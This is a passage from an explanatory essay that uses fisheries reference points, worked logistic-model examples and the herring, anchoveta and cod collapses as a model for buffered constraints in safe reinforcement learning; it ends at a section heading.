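# Precautionary reference points from fisheries as a model for constraints in safe reinforcement learning

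## Stocks that regenerate and agents that maximise reward

A precautionary reference point is a threshold that fisheries managers use to keep a fish population out of danger. Managers work out how small the population can get, or how hard boats can fish it, before reproduction suffers. They then act on a more cautious threshold because their estimates of the population are uncertain. The practice spread after several large fisheries collapsed while managers were aiming for the biggest catch that looked sustainable.

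Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning also restricts what the agent may do while it pursues the score.

Fisheries management and safe reinforcement learning both deal with a decision-maker who gains by drawing on something that recovers slowly and is hard to measure. A fishing fleet draws on fish stocks, an app that sends notifications draws on its users' attention, and an agency that hands its decisions to software may be drawing on public trust. Taking more brings an immediate gain, but the harm comes later.

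Researchers have already published much of this comparison, but in separate pieces. Ecologists and economists have modelled fisheries as reinforcement learning problems, as examples below show. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) put self-interested learning agents on a shared renewable stock, where overuse cuts off later supply. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) described a competition in which agents ran a simulated power grid and could send alarms to a human operator, whose attention was modelled as a renewable stock. Each alarm used one unit of attention, which refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a cap of three. The designers chose these numbers without measuring real operators, so the competition shows that attention can be modelled this way, but not whether human attention behaves like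 a renewable stock.

No published work seems to use the buffered limits of fisheries as a pattern for the constraints on a learning agent. Both that use and the idea that attention or trust has a danger level, as a fish stock does, are inferences from separate literatures.

### The logistic stock

The simplest standard model of a fished population tracks its biomass, the total weight of fish in the stock, from one year to the next:

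B(t+1) = B(t) + rB(t)(1 − B(t)/K) − C(t)

B(t) is the biomass at the start of year t, and C(t) is the catch during that year. K is the carrying capacity, the biomass at which an unfished stock stops growing because food and space run short. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the yearly growth per tonne of fish when the stock is so small that crowding does not matter. The middle term is the year's growth. Its bracket reduces growth per tonne as the stock gets larger, falling from close to 1 in a very small stock to 0 at K. Growth in tonnes is therefore low both when the stock is very small and when it is near K. QuantEcon's online lecture *Fishery Management* explains that a small stock has few spawners and a large one is crowded.

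A catch is sustainable if it equals the year's growth, since the stock then ends the year where it began. The largest sustainable catch is the peak of the growth curve, rB − rB²/K. The curve's slope, r − 2rB/K, is zero at B = K/2, where growth is r(K/2)(1 − 1/2) = rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The matching harvest rate, the share of the stock that the fleet removes each year, is (rK/4)/(K/2) = r/2.

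Take a stock with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 tonnes. Its MSY is 100 tonnes a year, at a stock of 500 tonnes and a harvest rate of 0.2. If the fleet holds some other harvest rate h for long enough, the stock settles at K(1 − h/r):

| Harvest rate | Stock in the long run (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 750 | 75 |
| 0.16 | 600 | 96 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.24 | 400 | 96 |
| 0.30 | 250 | 75 |
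| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A manager cannot tell from the catch alone which side of the peak a fishery is on. A fishery that lands 75 tonnes every year could have 750 tonnes of fish in the water or 250. A learning agent whose only feedback is its reward has the same problem.

It also matters whether the manager fixes the catch as a share of the stock or as a number of tonnes. Suppose bad years push the example stock down to 400 tonnes, where it grows by 96 tonnes a year. A harvest rate of 0.2 now takes 80 tonnes, and the stock recovers. A fixed quota of 100 tonnes exceeds the growth, so the stock shrinks and grows even less the next year. QuantEcon simulated 2,000 fisheries under each rule for a century, with r = 0.5 and random variation in growth. The two rules give the same catch in calm conditions, but 68.5% of the fisheries collapsed under the fixed quota and none did under the fixed share. The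 fixed share performed this well partly because the simulation applied it to the true stock, which no real manager can observe.

### States, actions and rewards

A catch that depends on the stock is an example of what reinforcement learning calls a policy: a rule that chooses an action in each state. The other terms are just as plain. A state is a description of the situation the agent faces, an action is one of the choices open to it, and the reward is the number it receives after acting. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, stresses that the agent's aim is the return, meaning the sum of all later rewards, and not the next reward alone:

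G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.95, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 60% of its full value. Bista's example is a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd earns the most reward immediately, but the drone's battery is low, and leaving to recharge may earn more over the whole mission.

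The formal model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

A fishery fits this form. The state is the biomass, the action is the year's catch, and the reward is the catch or the profit from it. The transitions follow the logistic equation with random variation added. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) models this problem with r = 0.4, K = 10 and a discount factor of 0.95. If one unit of biomass is 100 tonnes, this stock is the same as the example above. The reward for a catch h was 2h − 0.1h², each run lasted 500 periods, and no agent could take more than 1.5 units per period, which is 50%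 more than the MSY.

One of Rawat's agents maximised only the current period's profit. It took the full 1.5 units each period and earned more than the optimal policy for about 15 periods, until the fish ran out. After that, it could catch only what regrew and made about a sixth of the optimal policy's profit.

Maximising reward need not empty a fishery. Two other agents in the same experiment assumed the logistic form, estimated r and K from what they observed, and planned ahead. Over the full run they fell only about 14 units of profit short of the optimal policy, while the short-sighted agent fell 753 short. Catching the MSY in every period would earn 950. A fixed catch of half the MSY never emptied the stock, but it fell 447 units short. The two planning agents had the advantage of seeing the true stock and knowing the right shape of growth curve. Rawat also calculated the cap on catches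 from the true r and K, and notes that a learner without that knowledge would need some other way to bound its actions.

Planning ahead does not always save the stock either. *The Development and Diversity of Reference Points*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), notes that if a population grows more slowly than the discount rate, as with whales, strict economic logic favours catching everything now and investing the money. In the logistic model, a tonne of fish left in the water becomes at most 1 + r tonnes by next year, which the agent values at γ(1 + r). If that is less than 1, an agent rewarded only for its catch does best to take the whole stock at once. For r = 0.4, this happens when γ is below about 0.71, which would make the agent unusually impatient. For r = 0.02, it happens at any γ below about 0.98. Software agents may act many times an hour, so a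 resource that recovers over weeks regrows very little per step. Such an agent could have a perfect model of the resource and still run it down, because doing so maximises its reward.

### The stock nobody sees

Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, cite an analysis that puts the average error in estimates of stock size at about 36%, and an older one that puts it as high as 50%. Errors of that size can hide a decline. If the example stock is 400 tonnes but a survey overestimates it by 36%, the manager will believe it is 544 tonnes, safely above 500. The manager will then apply the harvest rate of 0.2 and allow a catch of 109 tonnes, which is 27% of the real stock and more than the 96 tonnes it grows in a year.

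Measurement error also breaks the Markov assumption, because the latest reading no longer contains all the relevant information about the stock. Memarzadeh and Boettiger give the example of four yearly surveys that read 51, 54, 49 and 51% of carrying capacity, followed by one that reads 75%. A rule that uses only the latest number would allow a huge catch, even though the earlier surveys give reason to suspect that the last one is wrong. The formal model for this case is the partially observed MDP, in which the agent keeps a belief about the hidden state and updates it with each new measurement.

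Three fishing rules were each tested in 100 simulated runs. The rule that is optimal with exact measurements closes the fishery when the stock is below the level that gives maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and takes the entire surplus when it is above. With a measurement error of just 15%, this rule earned less than a crude one that always fishes at 80% of the MSY rate, and when errors were large, the stock died out in many of its runs. The third rule, which interpreted each survey in light of earlier ones, kept the stock near the MSY level and earned the most.

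Studies that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to fisheries differ in whether the manager has exact measurements of the fish populations. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the manager measures every population exactly. Its agent matched the best simple rule on a single species and beat the standard rules on a model with three interacting species, two of them fished. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) is closer to real practice because its agent sets a yearly quota from imperfect measurements of total biomass and mean fish weight.

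### Target, limit and buffer

Fisheries managers deal with the hidden stock by setting a separate target and limit, two numbers that a pure maximiser would merge. FAO defines a target, in almost these words, as a state to aim for and a limit as a state to avoid. Its guidance expects fishing to fluctuate around a target, so a small miss is no cause for alarm unless the misses keep falling on the same side. Crossing a limit even once, however, may call for an immediate cut in fishing.

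For decades MSY was the target. *Reference points for fisheries management* (Caddy and Mahon, 1995) suggested that it might serve better as a limit, and that year's United Nations agreement on shared fish stocks moved in that direction. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the agreement treats the fishing rate that produces MSY as a minimum standard for limits. A stock of 500 tonnes is in no danger in the logistic model, but the limit allows for error in estimating that rate. FAO considers it unusual to know the fishing effort that yields MSY to within 20%, so a fleet that aims for exactly that rate will often exceed it without anyone noticing.

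The buffer is the distance a manager keeps from the limit because estimates can be wrong. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reference Points & Rules* advises a larger buffer where uncertainty is greater or the stock more vulnerable. Suppose the limit on the example stock's harvest rate is 0.2, and the real rate can turn out up to 20% higher than the intended one. The manager should then aim for no more than 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167. Fishing at that rate keeps roughly 583 tonnes in the water and yields 97 tonnes a year, only 3 below the maximum. If the real rate can be 40% higher, the intended rate drops to 0.143 and the catch to 92 tonnes. As FAO also argues, a manager with more precise data can therefore fish harder at the same risk of crossing the limit.

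In an MDP, the reward serves as a target. A constrained MDP, which also caps the expected total of a separate cost, adds something like a limit. To add a buffer as well, a designer has to decide how wrong the agent's estimates could be.

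## Why managing for the largest catch failed

Suppose the manager of the example stock estimates its carrying capacity, K, at 1,200 tonnes when it is actually 1,000. The formula rK/4 then gives an MSY of 120 tonnes a year, although the stock never grows by more than 100. If the fleet lands 120 tonnes every year, starting from a stock of 500, the fish run out in the 14th year. If the fleet instead takes 24% of the stock each year, the first catch is the same 120 tonnes, but the stock settles at 400 tonnes and keeps yielding 96 a year.

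| Start of year | Stock under a fixed catch of 120 (tonnes) | Stock under a harvest rate of 0.24 (tonnes) | That year's catch at a rate of 0.24 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 120 |
| 6 | 395 | 435 | 105 |
| 11 | 241 | 414 | 99 |
| 14 | 64 | 408 | 98 |

The outcomes differ because a fixed catch takes a growing share of the stock as it shrinks, while a fixed harvest rate takes the same share. In the logistic model, each tonne of fish grows by r(1 − B/K) a year, which rises from 0.2 at a stock of 500 tonnes to 0.24 at 400 because there is less crowding. A harvest rate of 0.24 therefore stops the decline at 400 tonnes, where growth equals the catch. A fixed catch of 120 tonnes removes 24% of a 500-tonne stock, 30% of a 400-tonne stock and 60% of a 200-tonne one. Growth stays below the catch, and the stock loses more each year. The decline doesn't show in the landings, which stay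 at 120 tonnes until the final year.

A manager who sets a harvest rate may not make this mistake, because the MSY rate is r/2 and does not depend on K. The manager would have to overestimate r by 20% to set the rate at 0.24, and even that is well below 0.4, twice the correct value, where harvesting empties the stock. A fixed catch of 101 tonnes, just 1% too high, also empties the stock, though that takes about 75 years.

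A quota of exactly 100 tonnes is hardly safer, because QuantEcon shows that the stock returns to its resting point of 500 tonnes only if it starts above that level. With a smaller quota of 80 tonnes a year, the stock rests at about 724 tonnes and recovers from any disturbance that leaves it above 276 tonnes, but fishing at that quota empties the stock if it falls below 276.

Fisheries scientists knew of this weakness as early as 1973, when Gulland and Boerema wrote in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* that the sustainable yield was an incomplete guide for complex stocks. They proposed several alternatives, including the catch that matches a desired harvest rate.

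### How managers come to overestimate a stock

Managers often estimated MSY from records of catch and fishing effort, such as the number of traps set or days spent at sea. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About MSY and OY*, a guide for American fishery councils, Zuboy and Jones (1980) write that this method assumes the environment stays constant, the stock has fully adjusted to the current level of fishing, and a unit of effort always catches the same share of the fish. They concede that no fishery meets all these assumptions.

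Zuboy and Jones give an example from Puerto Rico's spiny lobster fishery, where scientists estimated the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) from only two years of data. Fishers landed 467,000 pounds with 4,473 traps in 1951, and 480,000 pounds with 8,271 traps in 1976. A straight line through the two catch rates gave an MSY of 516,000 pounds. Because a line fits any two points perfectly, scientists could not estimate the error in this number from the data. Zuboy and Jones also warn that a common shortcut, calculating total effort from the catch and the catch rate, produces the familiar dome-shaped yield curve even from random numbers.

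A manager who averages early catches will overestimate what the stock can sustain. When a fleet reduces the example stock from 1,000 tonnes to 500, it lands 500 tonnes of accumulated fish on top of the yearly growth, and it can do so only once. For Pacific salmon, *Two Mechanisms That Make it Impossible to Maintain Peak-Period Yields From Stocks of Pacific Salmon and Other Fishes* puts the peak catch at 30–60% above the sustainable one.

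More data would help, but the most useful data come from overfishing. Zuboy and Jones note that the model predicts maximum sustainable yield best after the fleet has exceeded it, when cutting back is harder. FAO adds that only overfishing reveals whether the catch drops or levels off beyond the peak. A learning agent that has to find the peak by trial and error has the same difficulty.

Errors in the estimate of biomass can be worse than errors in K, because a harvest rate protects the stock only if the estimate falls when the stock does. If the manager keeps believing that the example stock holds 500 tonnes, a rate of 0.24 allows a catch of 120 tonnes every year, and the fish still run out in the 14th year.

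The catch per unit of effort can cause this error. Managers who use it to measure the stock assume that it equals qB, where B is the stock and q is the share of it that one unit of effort catches. But many fish gather in shoals, and skippers look for them. If the stock halves while better sonar and tighter shoals double q, the catch per unit of effort stays the same. A software agent that judged a resource by its own success rate could make the same mistake. For example, an app might record a steady response rate to its notifications because the users most tired of them had already switched them off.

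### Bad years and boats that stay

A manager who estimates every average correctly can still lose the stock because of one bad year. If cold water halves one year's growth while the example stock holds 500 tonnes, a fixed quota of 100 tonnes a year eventually empties it, even if every later year is normal. With a stock of 750 tonnes and a quota of 75, the same bad year leaves about 713 tonnes, which grow by 82 tonnes a year, more than the quota, so the stock recovers.

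Heavy fishing also slows recovery when the manager sets a harvest rate. In the logistic model, a small disturbance shrinks each year by a share of r − h, where h is the harvest rate. With r at 0.4, the stock recovers half of a small loss in about two years if h is 0.1, in three years if it is 0.2, and in more than six if it is 0.3. FAO cites theoretical work that also concludes that stocks fished above the MSY rate fluctuate more and take longer to return to equilibrium. The fleet also removes the older fish, so the catch comes to depend on the size of the latest generation of young.

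Cutting the catch after a bad year is difficult because people have already invested in boats. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993), in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*, describe a ratchet. A run of good years encourages owners to buy vessels and build processing plants, and nothing restrains this investment. When conditions return to normal, jobs and loans depend on the larger catch, so the industry asks the government for help. Subsidies then keep the extra boats at sea.

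Industry pressure can also affect which scientists are heard. Ludwig and colleagues report that California's state scientists warned early on that the sardine catch could not grow without limit, and recommended a yearly quota. The fishing industry opposed the quota and found other scientists who would say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible.

### When a small stock does not bounce back

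The logistic model is optimistic about small stocks. It gives them the fastest growth per tonne, so a remnant of 50 tonnes would grow by 38% a year if the fleet left it alone. Depensation means the opposite: growth per individual falls when the stock becomes small, for instance because spawners have trouble finding each other. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, present a modified logistic model with this effect. Below a quarter of the unfished stock, it multiplies growth by 4B/K:

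growth = (4B/K) × rB(1 − B/K), for B below K/4

At 100 tonnes, the example stock now grows by 14 tonnes a year instead of 36. The highest harvest rate it can survive drops from just under 0.4 to 0.3. Below that rate, whether the stock survives depends on its starting size. At 0.24, a large stock still settles at 400 tonnes, but one that has fallen below about 184 tonnes keeps shrinking until the fleet fishes less.

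Hysteresis makes recovery harder still. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) models it with two thresholds. The stock loses much of its ability to reproduce when it falls below the lower threshold, and regains it only above the higher one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.2 when the stock falls below 250 tonnes, and returns to 0.4 only above 400 tonnes. Before r drops, the fleet can take 29% of the stock a year and the stock holds steady at 275 tonnes. Afterwards, the stock can grow past 400 tonnes only if the fleet takes less than 12% a year.

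To also derives the harvest plan that maximises discounted benefit for a planner who knows everything about the resource. In some cases, the best plan runs the stock down exactly to the tipping point and holds it there. With hysteresis, a small disturbance then pushes the stock past that point. If the loss of fertility is large, the best plan from there is to leave the stock depleted, because rebuilding it would take too many years of small catches. An agent that maximised discounted reward would arrive at the same plan.

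### Herring, anchoveta and cod

In the 1950s the spawning biomass of Norwegian spring-spawning herring was above 10 million tonnes. *A review of the process leading to the establishment of limit and precautionary reference points* (Røttingen, 2000) reports that the fleets landed a record 2 million tonnes in 1966 and caught nothing five or six years later. Røttingen writes that the collapse had many causes, but the only one he names, and calls important, is that the fishing countries had no agreement to limit catches or effort. Because no international quota existed to carry out scientists' advice, the collapse is weak evidence against maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a target.

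The herring's spawning biomass was below 2.5 million tonnes in 18 of the years between 1970 and the end of the century, and 17 of those 18 years produced few young. This fits depensation but does not prove it, because fewer spawners produce fewer young in any model. Proof would require a fall in the number of young per spawner. The one good year, 1983, came from a spawning biomass of only about half a million tonnes, which suggests that the environment mattered too. Norway limited the catch to roughly 5% of the stock a year during the rebuilding, and fishing returned to ordinary levels in the mid-1990s, so whatever slowed the recovery was not permanent.

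Peruvian anchoveta supported the world's largest fishery in the early 1970s. Its managers relied on sustainable-yield calculations. QuantEcon explains that these left out El Niño, a recurring warming that disrupts the cold, nutrient-rich currents the fish depend on. A strong El Niño arrived in 1972–73, when the stock was already heavily fished. Ludwig and colleagues report that the catch fell from a high of 10 million tonnes to almost nothing within a few years.

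Scientists had studied the anchoveta closely before and after its collapse, yet two decades later, according to Ludwig and colleagues, they still disagreed about how much of it was due to El Niño and how much to fishing. The two effects may be impossible to separate, because a heavily fished stock can collapse in a bad year that a lightly fished one would survive. In that case, neither cause would have been enough alone. Whatever the contribution of each, managers can control only the fishing.

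Northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, collapsed twice. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, fishers took about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. European trawlers helped push the catch to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock collapsed. An international commission began setting quotas for the stock in 1973. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* explains that the commission overestimated both the number of cod and how fast they multiplied. It set the 1974 quota at 657,000 tonnes, but the fleets could catch only about 372,000. By 1977 the harvestable biomass was 82% lower than in 1962.

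That year Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast and adopted a more cautious target than the maximum. As boats fish harder, each extra unit of fishing adds less to the catch. Canada's target, F0.1, was the rate at which an extra unit adds only a tenth of what the first unit added. For northern cod this meant taking 16–20% of the exploitable stock a year. QuantEcon lists the second cod collapse among the failures of MSY-based management, but Canada's official target included a safety margin.

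| Year | Quota (thousand tonnes) | Reported catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1982 | 230 | 230 |
| 1986 | 266 | 251 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |

Measurement error erased the margin. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the report of a government-appointed panel, concluded that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the target. The stock still grew until 1984 because many young fish had joined it, and this growth convinced scientists, who had only short data series and unreliable catch reports, that the plan was working. Harris also suspected that trawler catch rates made the stock look healthier than it was, because the trawlers fished on dense spawning groups and kept improving their equipment.

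Coastal fishers had doubts. Their catch, taken with stationary traps, nets and lines, fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. Harris thought the fishers' growing scepticism should have served as a warning. The signal was ambiguous, however, because the coastal catch had recovered to 101,000 tonnes by 1988.

It is still unclear how much of the error the catch rates caused. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* (2005) discusses them among the supposed lessons from the collapse, some of which researchers had not checked against the data.

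Even after the science improved, political pressure kept quotas too high. In January 1989 government scientists advised that the F0.1 target now required a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set 235,000 to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". A year later Harris put fishing mortality at 0.45 or more, which removes about a third of the fish in a year. He saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival, but he urged cutting fishing mortality to 0.30 at once and then to 0.20. The minister refused a further cut in the 1990 quota because of the hardship it would cause.

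Emery puts the spawning biomass at 1.6 million tonnes in the early 1960s and about 400,000 in 1988. By mid-1992 it was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes. That June, an international scientific council suggested treating 50,000 tonnes as the F0.1 catch for the year, when the quota was still 120,000. Canada closed the fishery on 2 July for a planned two years, but the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

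Almost everyone accepts that the quotas were too high, but there is less agreement that they explain the whole collapse. The scientific council called the cause unclear. It noted unusually cold water, and thought seals could have contributed to the decline but could not account for it. Canadian officials blamed foreign fleets, which by Canada's estimate caught far more than they reported. Rose (2000) describes a polarised debate over fishing and the environment, and argues that recovery depended on better environmental conditions and returning adult fish.

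*Why do fish stocks collapse?* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, 1997) provides evidence for the fishing explanation from six cod stocks in Atlantic Canada. In each stock, young cod died at higher rates when fishing mortality among adults was high. This would happen if crews were throwing small fish overboard, which would also mean that the reported catches were too low. But the environment could produce the same pattern if harsh conditions killed fish of every age and the assessment attributed the extra adult deaths to fishing.

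The failure to recover is just as hard to interpret. To considers northern cod to fit the pattern of hysteresis because the stock recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016 and then levelled off. But a lasting change in the ocean could produce the same record, and his theoretical model does not test one explanation against the other.

### Whether the target was at fault

The best-known attack on MSY came in 1976, before Canada's cod quotas had begun to rise. The fisheries scientist Peter Larkin made it in a keynote address to the American Fisheries Society, published the next year as *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*. He compared MSY to the doctrine of a religious movement, in a line Levinton quotes in *Is Fisheries Policy at Odds with Managing Marine Ecosystems*. As Ludwig and colleagues summarise his case, scientists had never been able to control how, where and how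 much people fished, and whole substocks of herring, cod, salmon and other fish had been lost as a result. Larkin concluded that a fishery cannot keep delivering an MSY calculated from its past catches.

A substock can disappear when a manager sets one harvest rate for the whole stock. Suppose the example stock is two separate populations, each with a carrying capacity of 500 tonnes, one with r = 0.6 and the other with r = 0.2. Their average is 0.4, so the manager expects 100 tonnes a year at a harvest rate of 0.2. At that rate the slow population dies out, and the fast one settles at 333 tonnes and yields 67 tonnes a year. To sustain the full 100 tonnes, the fleet would have to fish the two populations separately, at a rate of 0.3 for the fast one and 0.1 for the slow one.

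Ludwig and colleagues go further than Larkin and doubt that science can fix the problem. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on an ocean, so experts will keep disagreeing about why stocks collapse. Natural variation hides overfishing until it is severe. Experiments that might find the best harvest rate would require the industry to catch less now, with no guarantee of catching more later. They add that knowledge alone would not be enough, since farmers kept irrigating dry land long after people knew that it ruins the soil with salt. They advise managers to act before scientists agree, distrust claims of sustainability, hedge, prefer reversible actions, and treat the motives of the people who fish as part of the system.

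They also claim that overexploitation is inevitable, which is too strong. The herring came back, and their own article describes record salmon catches in Alaska after managers let more fish spawn, with help from favourable ocean conditions. Rosenberg, Fogarty and colleagues (1993), in *Achieving Sustainable Use of Renewable Resources*, replied that overfishing is neither inevitable nor always irreversible, and that poor scientific advice is not usually the cause. They blame open access, which lets anyone join the fishery, and officials who take risks when the evidence is uncertain.

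Pauly and Froese defend the concept of MSY. By their account, it entered international politics in 1949 as a curve with no theory behind it. An American official used it to argue that fleets were taking too little tuna off Latin America, where the United States wanted to fish, and too much salmon off Alaska, where Japan did. The logistic model gave MSY a scientific basis in 1954, but managers kept misusing it. They calculated a single MSY for populations of orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, on separate underwater mountains, and many of those populations collapsed.

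The history of Pacific lingcod supports the defenders of MSY. Boats off the American west coast fished it above the MSY rate for nearly three decades, and by 1993 the stock had fallen to 27% of the level that gives MSY. A rebuilding plan based on MSY then cut catches sharply, and the stock rose back above the MSY level in 2004. QuantEcon presents this as a success for MSY, but adds that an unusually good generation of young fish in 1999 sped up the recovery.

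In the 1980s, the quotas for northern cod rested on an estimate of the stock that was far too high, so stricter enforcement would have changed little. From 1982 to 1988 the reported catch exceeded the quota only once, by about 1%, and the scientists believed that the fleet was meeting a cautious target. Poor enforcement and weak political will do not explain the cod fishery of that decade, though they explain the herring collapse well and much of what happened to northern cod after 1989.

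Like the 1995 United Nations agreement, Pauly and Froese would treat MSY as a limit rather than return to it as a target, keeping the stock above the MSY level. They point out that a manager who aimed for MSY with complete success would still have a 50% chance of finding the stock below that level.

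## How a buffered limit is set and how the catch responds

The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), which covers fish that move between national waters and the high seas, made the distinction between targets and limits part of international law. Its Annex II requires states to set targets and limits for each stock and to agree in advance what they will do when a stock approaches or crosses them. Fishing may overshoot a target in some years, though not on average, but states must keep the risk of crossing a limit "very low". They may not delay action because data are missing. If they know little about a stock, they must set provisional values, for instance by basing them on a similar stock, and monitor the fishery more closely.

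The Agreement calls both targets and limits "precautionary reference points". European fisheries scientists use the phrase only for a limit with a safety margin added.

Annex II makes the MSY fishing rate a minimum standard for limits, so a state may choose a stricter limit but not a looser one. This posed a problem for the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), because its founding convention implies that the same rate is the target. Fleets aiming for a target rate exceed it about half the time, so that rate cannot also serve as a limit.

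The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fisheries in the northeast Atlantic. ICES's *Working Group on Precautionary Approach Terminology* (2001) compared how three organisations had handled the clause. ICCAT's scientists had put off choosing a limit until they could run simulations for each stock. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) had adopted the MSY rate as its limit. ICES had left out the MSY rate because it considered the rate extremely hard to estimate reliably.

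In 2009, ICES revised its advice into a harvest control rule aimed at MSY, according to *ICES advisory framework 1977–2012*. It now recommends fishing a healthy stock at the MSY rate, unless that rate is too risky. Managers elsewhere almost always treat the MSY rate as the most they will allow, as Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022) found in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)*. ICES therefore depends heavily on its biomass thresholds to keep stocks out of danger.

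### Finding the limit

ICES calls its biomass limit Blim. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) defines it as the stock size below which there is a high risk of reduced recruitment. To find it, scientists plot the spawning biomass of each past year against the number of young fish that joined the stock. They often fit a line with a single bend:

recruitment = a × S, for S below the breakpoint

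recruitment = a × breakpoint, for S above it

S is the spawning biomass and a is the number of recruits per tonne of spawners. Above the breakpoint, extra spawners add no recruits on average. Below it, every tonne of spawners the fleet removes reduces the number of recruits. ICES's *Hake (Merluccius merluccius) in subareas 4, 6, and 7* (2025) uses the breakpoint, 61,563 tonnes of spawning females, as the limit for northern hake.

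Many plots show no bend. ICES may then set the limit at the lowest spawning biomass on record, on the grounds that the stock has survived it. In ICES's *Whiting (Merlangius merlangus) in divisions 7.b–c and 7.e–k* (2025), the limit for Celtic Sea whiting is 36,571 tonnes, the estimate for 2008, because the stock recovered from that level. The latest assessment shows spawning biomass nearly doubling in the three years after 2008, helped by two large generations of young fish, 1.1 billion in 2008 and 1.5 billion in 2009. But the median generation in 2015–2024 was 274 million, so a stock of 36,571 tonnes might not recover as well today.

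The choice between these methods can matter more than the size of the buffer. Whiting's Blim was the lowest stock size scientists had observed. Hake fell to about 29,000 tonnes in 1998, so if ICES had set its limit the same way, that limit would be no higher than 29,000 tonnes, less than half the current one. Hake later recovered, which shows that it can come back from well below its Blim. ICES's working group had already complained in 2001 that advice did not distinguish between a level where recruitment is known to be poor and a level below which recruitment is unknown.

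Albertsen and colleagues compared the limits of 69 stocks with estimates of what each stock would weigh if nobody fished it. The limits ranged from 1.3% to 38% of that unfished biomass, and half were below 10%. Albertsen and colleagues recommended using a breakpoint as the limit only where the data show one clearly, and otherwise setting the limit at a plausible share of the unfished biomass, such as 10–25%.

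*Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022) reported no consensus on this proposal. About two thirds of the best-assessed stocks would get a limit based on their unfished biomass, which is hard to estimate for stocks that people have fished heavily for generations, such as North Sea cod. Limits set as a percentage of such an uncertain figure may look more consistent across stocks without being any more accurate.

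Depensation, the fall in population growth per individual at small stock sizes, also complicates the choice of Blim. ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* (2024) recommended setting Blim above the depensation threshold wherever scientists can estimate one. It also suggested checking every limit against the unfished biomass.

### Adding the buffer

ICES calls the buffered limit Bpa, for "precautionary approach", and calculates it from the limit:

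Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spawning biomass estimate, measures the estimate's error. For small values, it is close to a percentage error. With σ at 0.20, about two thirds of estimates fall between 18% below the real stock and 22% above it. Logarithms suit this problem because errors tend to grow with the size of the stock and biomass cannot be negative.

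The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the true stock is exactly at Blim, and the logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed around the logarithm of the true value with standard deviation σ. The estimate then has a 5% chance of exceeding the buffer, Blim × exp(1.645σ).

Managers want to know the reverse probability, that the real stock is below the limit when the estimate is exactly at Bpa. This is also 5% if no other evidence suggests that the estimate is too high or too low. If catches have been falling for years, the risk may be higher.

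ICES's advice on blue whiting (2024) applies the same formula to a much larger stock:

| Stock | Limit, Blim (tonnes) | σ | Multiplier | Buffered limit, Bpa (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern hake (females only) | 61,563 | 0.147 | 1.27 | 78,405 |
| Celtic Sea whiting | 36,571 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 50,818 |
| Blue whiting | 1,500,000 | 0.246 | 1.50 | 2,250,000 |

Enforcing a stricter limit than the real one to allow for error is what control engineers call constraint tightening.

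The 5% figure is accurate only if σ is, and for whiting ICES used a default value. If the true σ were 0.36, close to the average error in stock estimates that Memarzadeh and Boettiger cite, a stock estimated at 50,818 tonnes would have an 18% chance of being below the limit. ICES would have to raise the buffered limit to about 66,100 tonnes to bring that chance back to 5%.

The formula also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. ICES reports that its whiting assessment tends to overestimate spawning biomass. If it typically overestimated by 20%, the 5% risk would be 23%, even with σ correct. A wider buffer can compensate for this bias, but only if someone has noticed it.

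Replacing the assessment model can shift an estimate by more than the buffer. The older model for western horse mackerel put the stock below Blim, which led to advice for zero catch. PelAC (2025), a European advisory council on fisheries for species such as herring and mackerel, notes that the model adopted in 2024 puts the stock around the level at which ICES would allow the full harvest rate. A σ calculated within one model is a poor guide to how much another model's estimate would differ.

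### A cap on long-term risk

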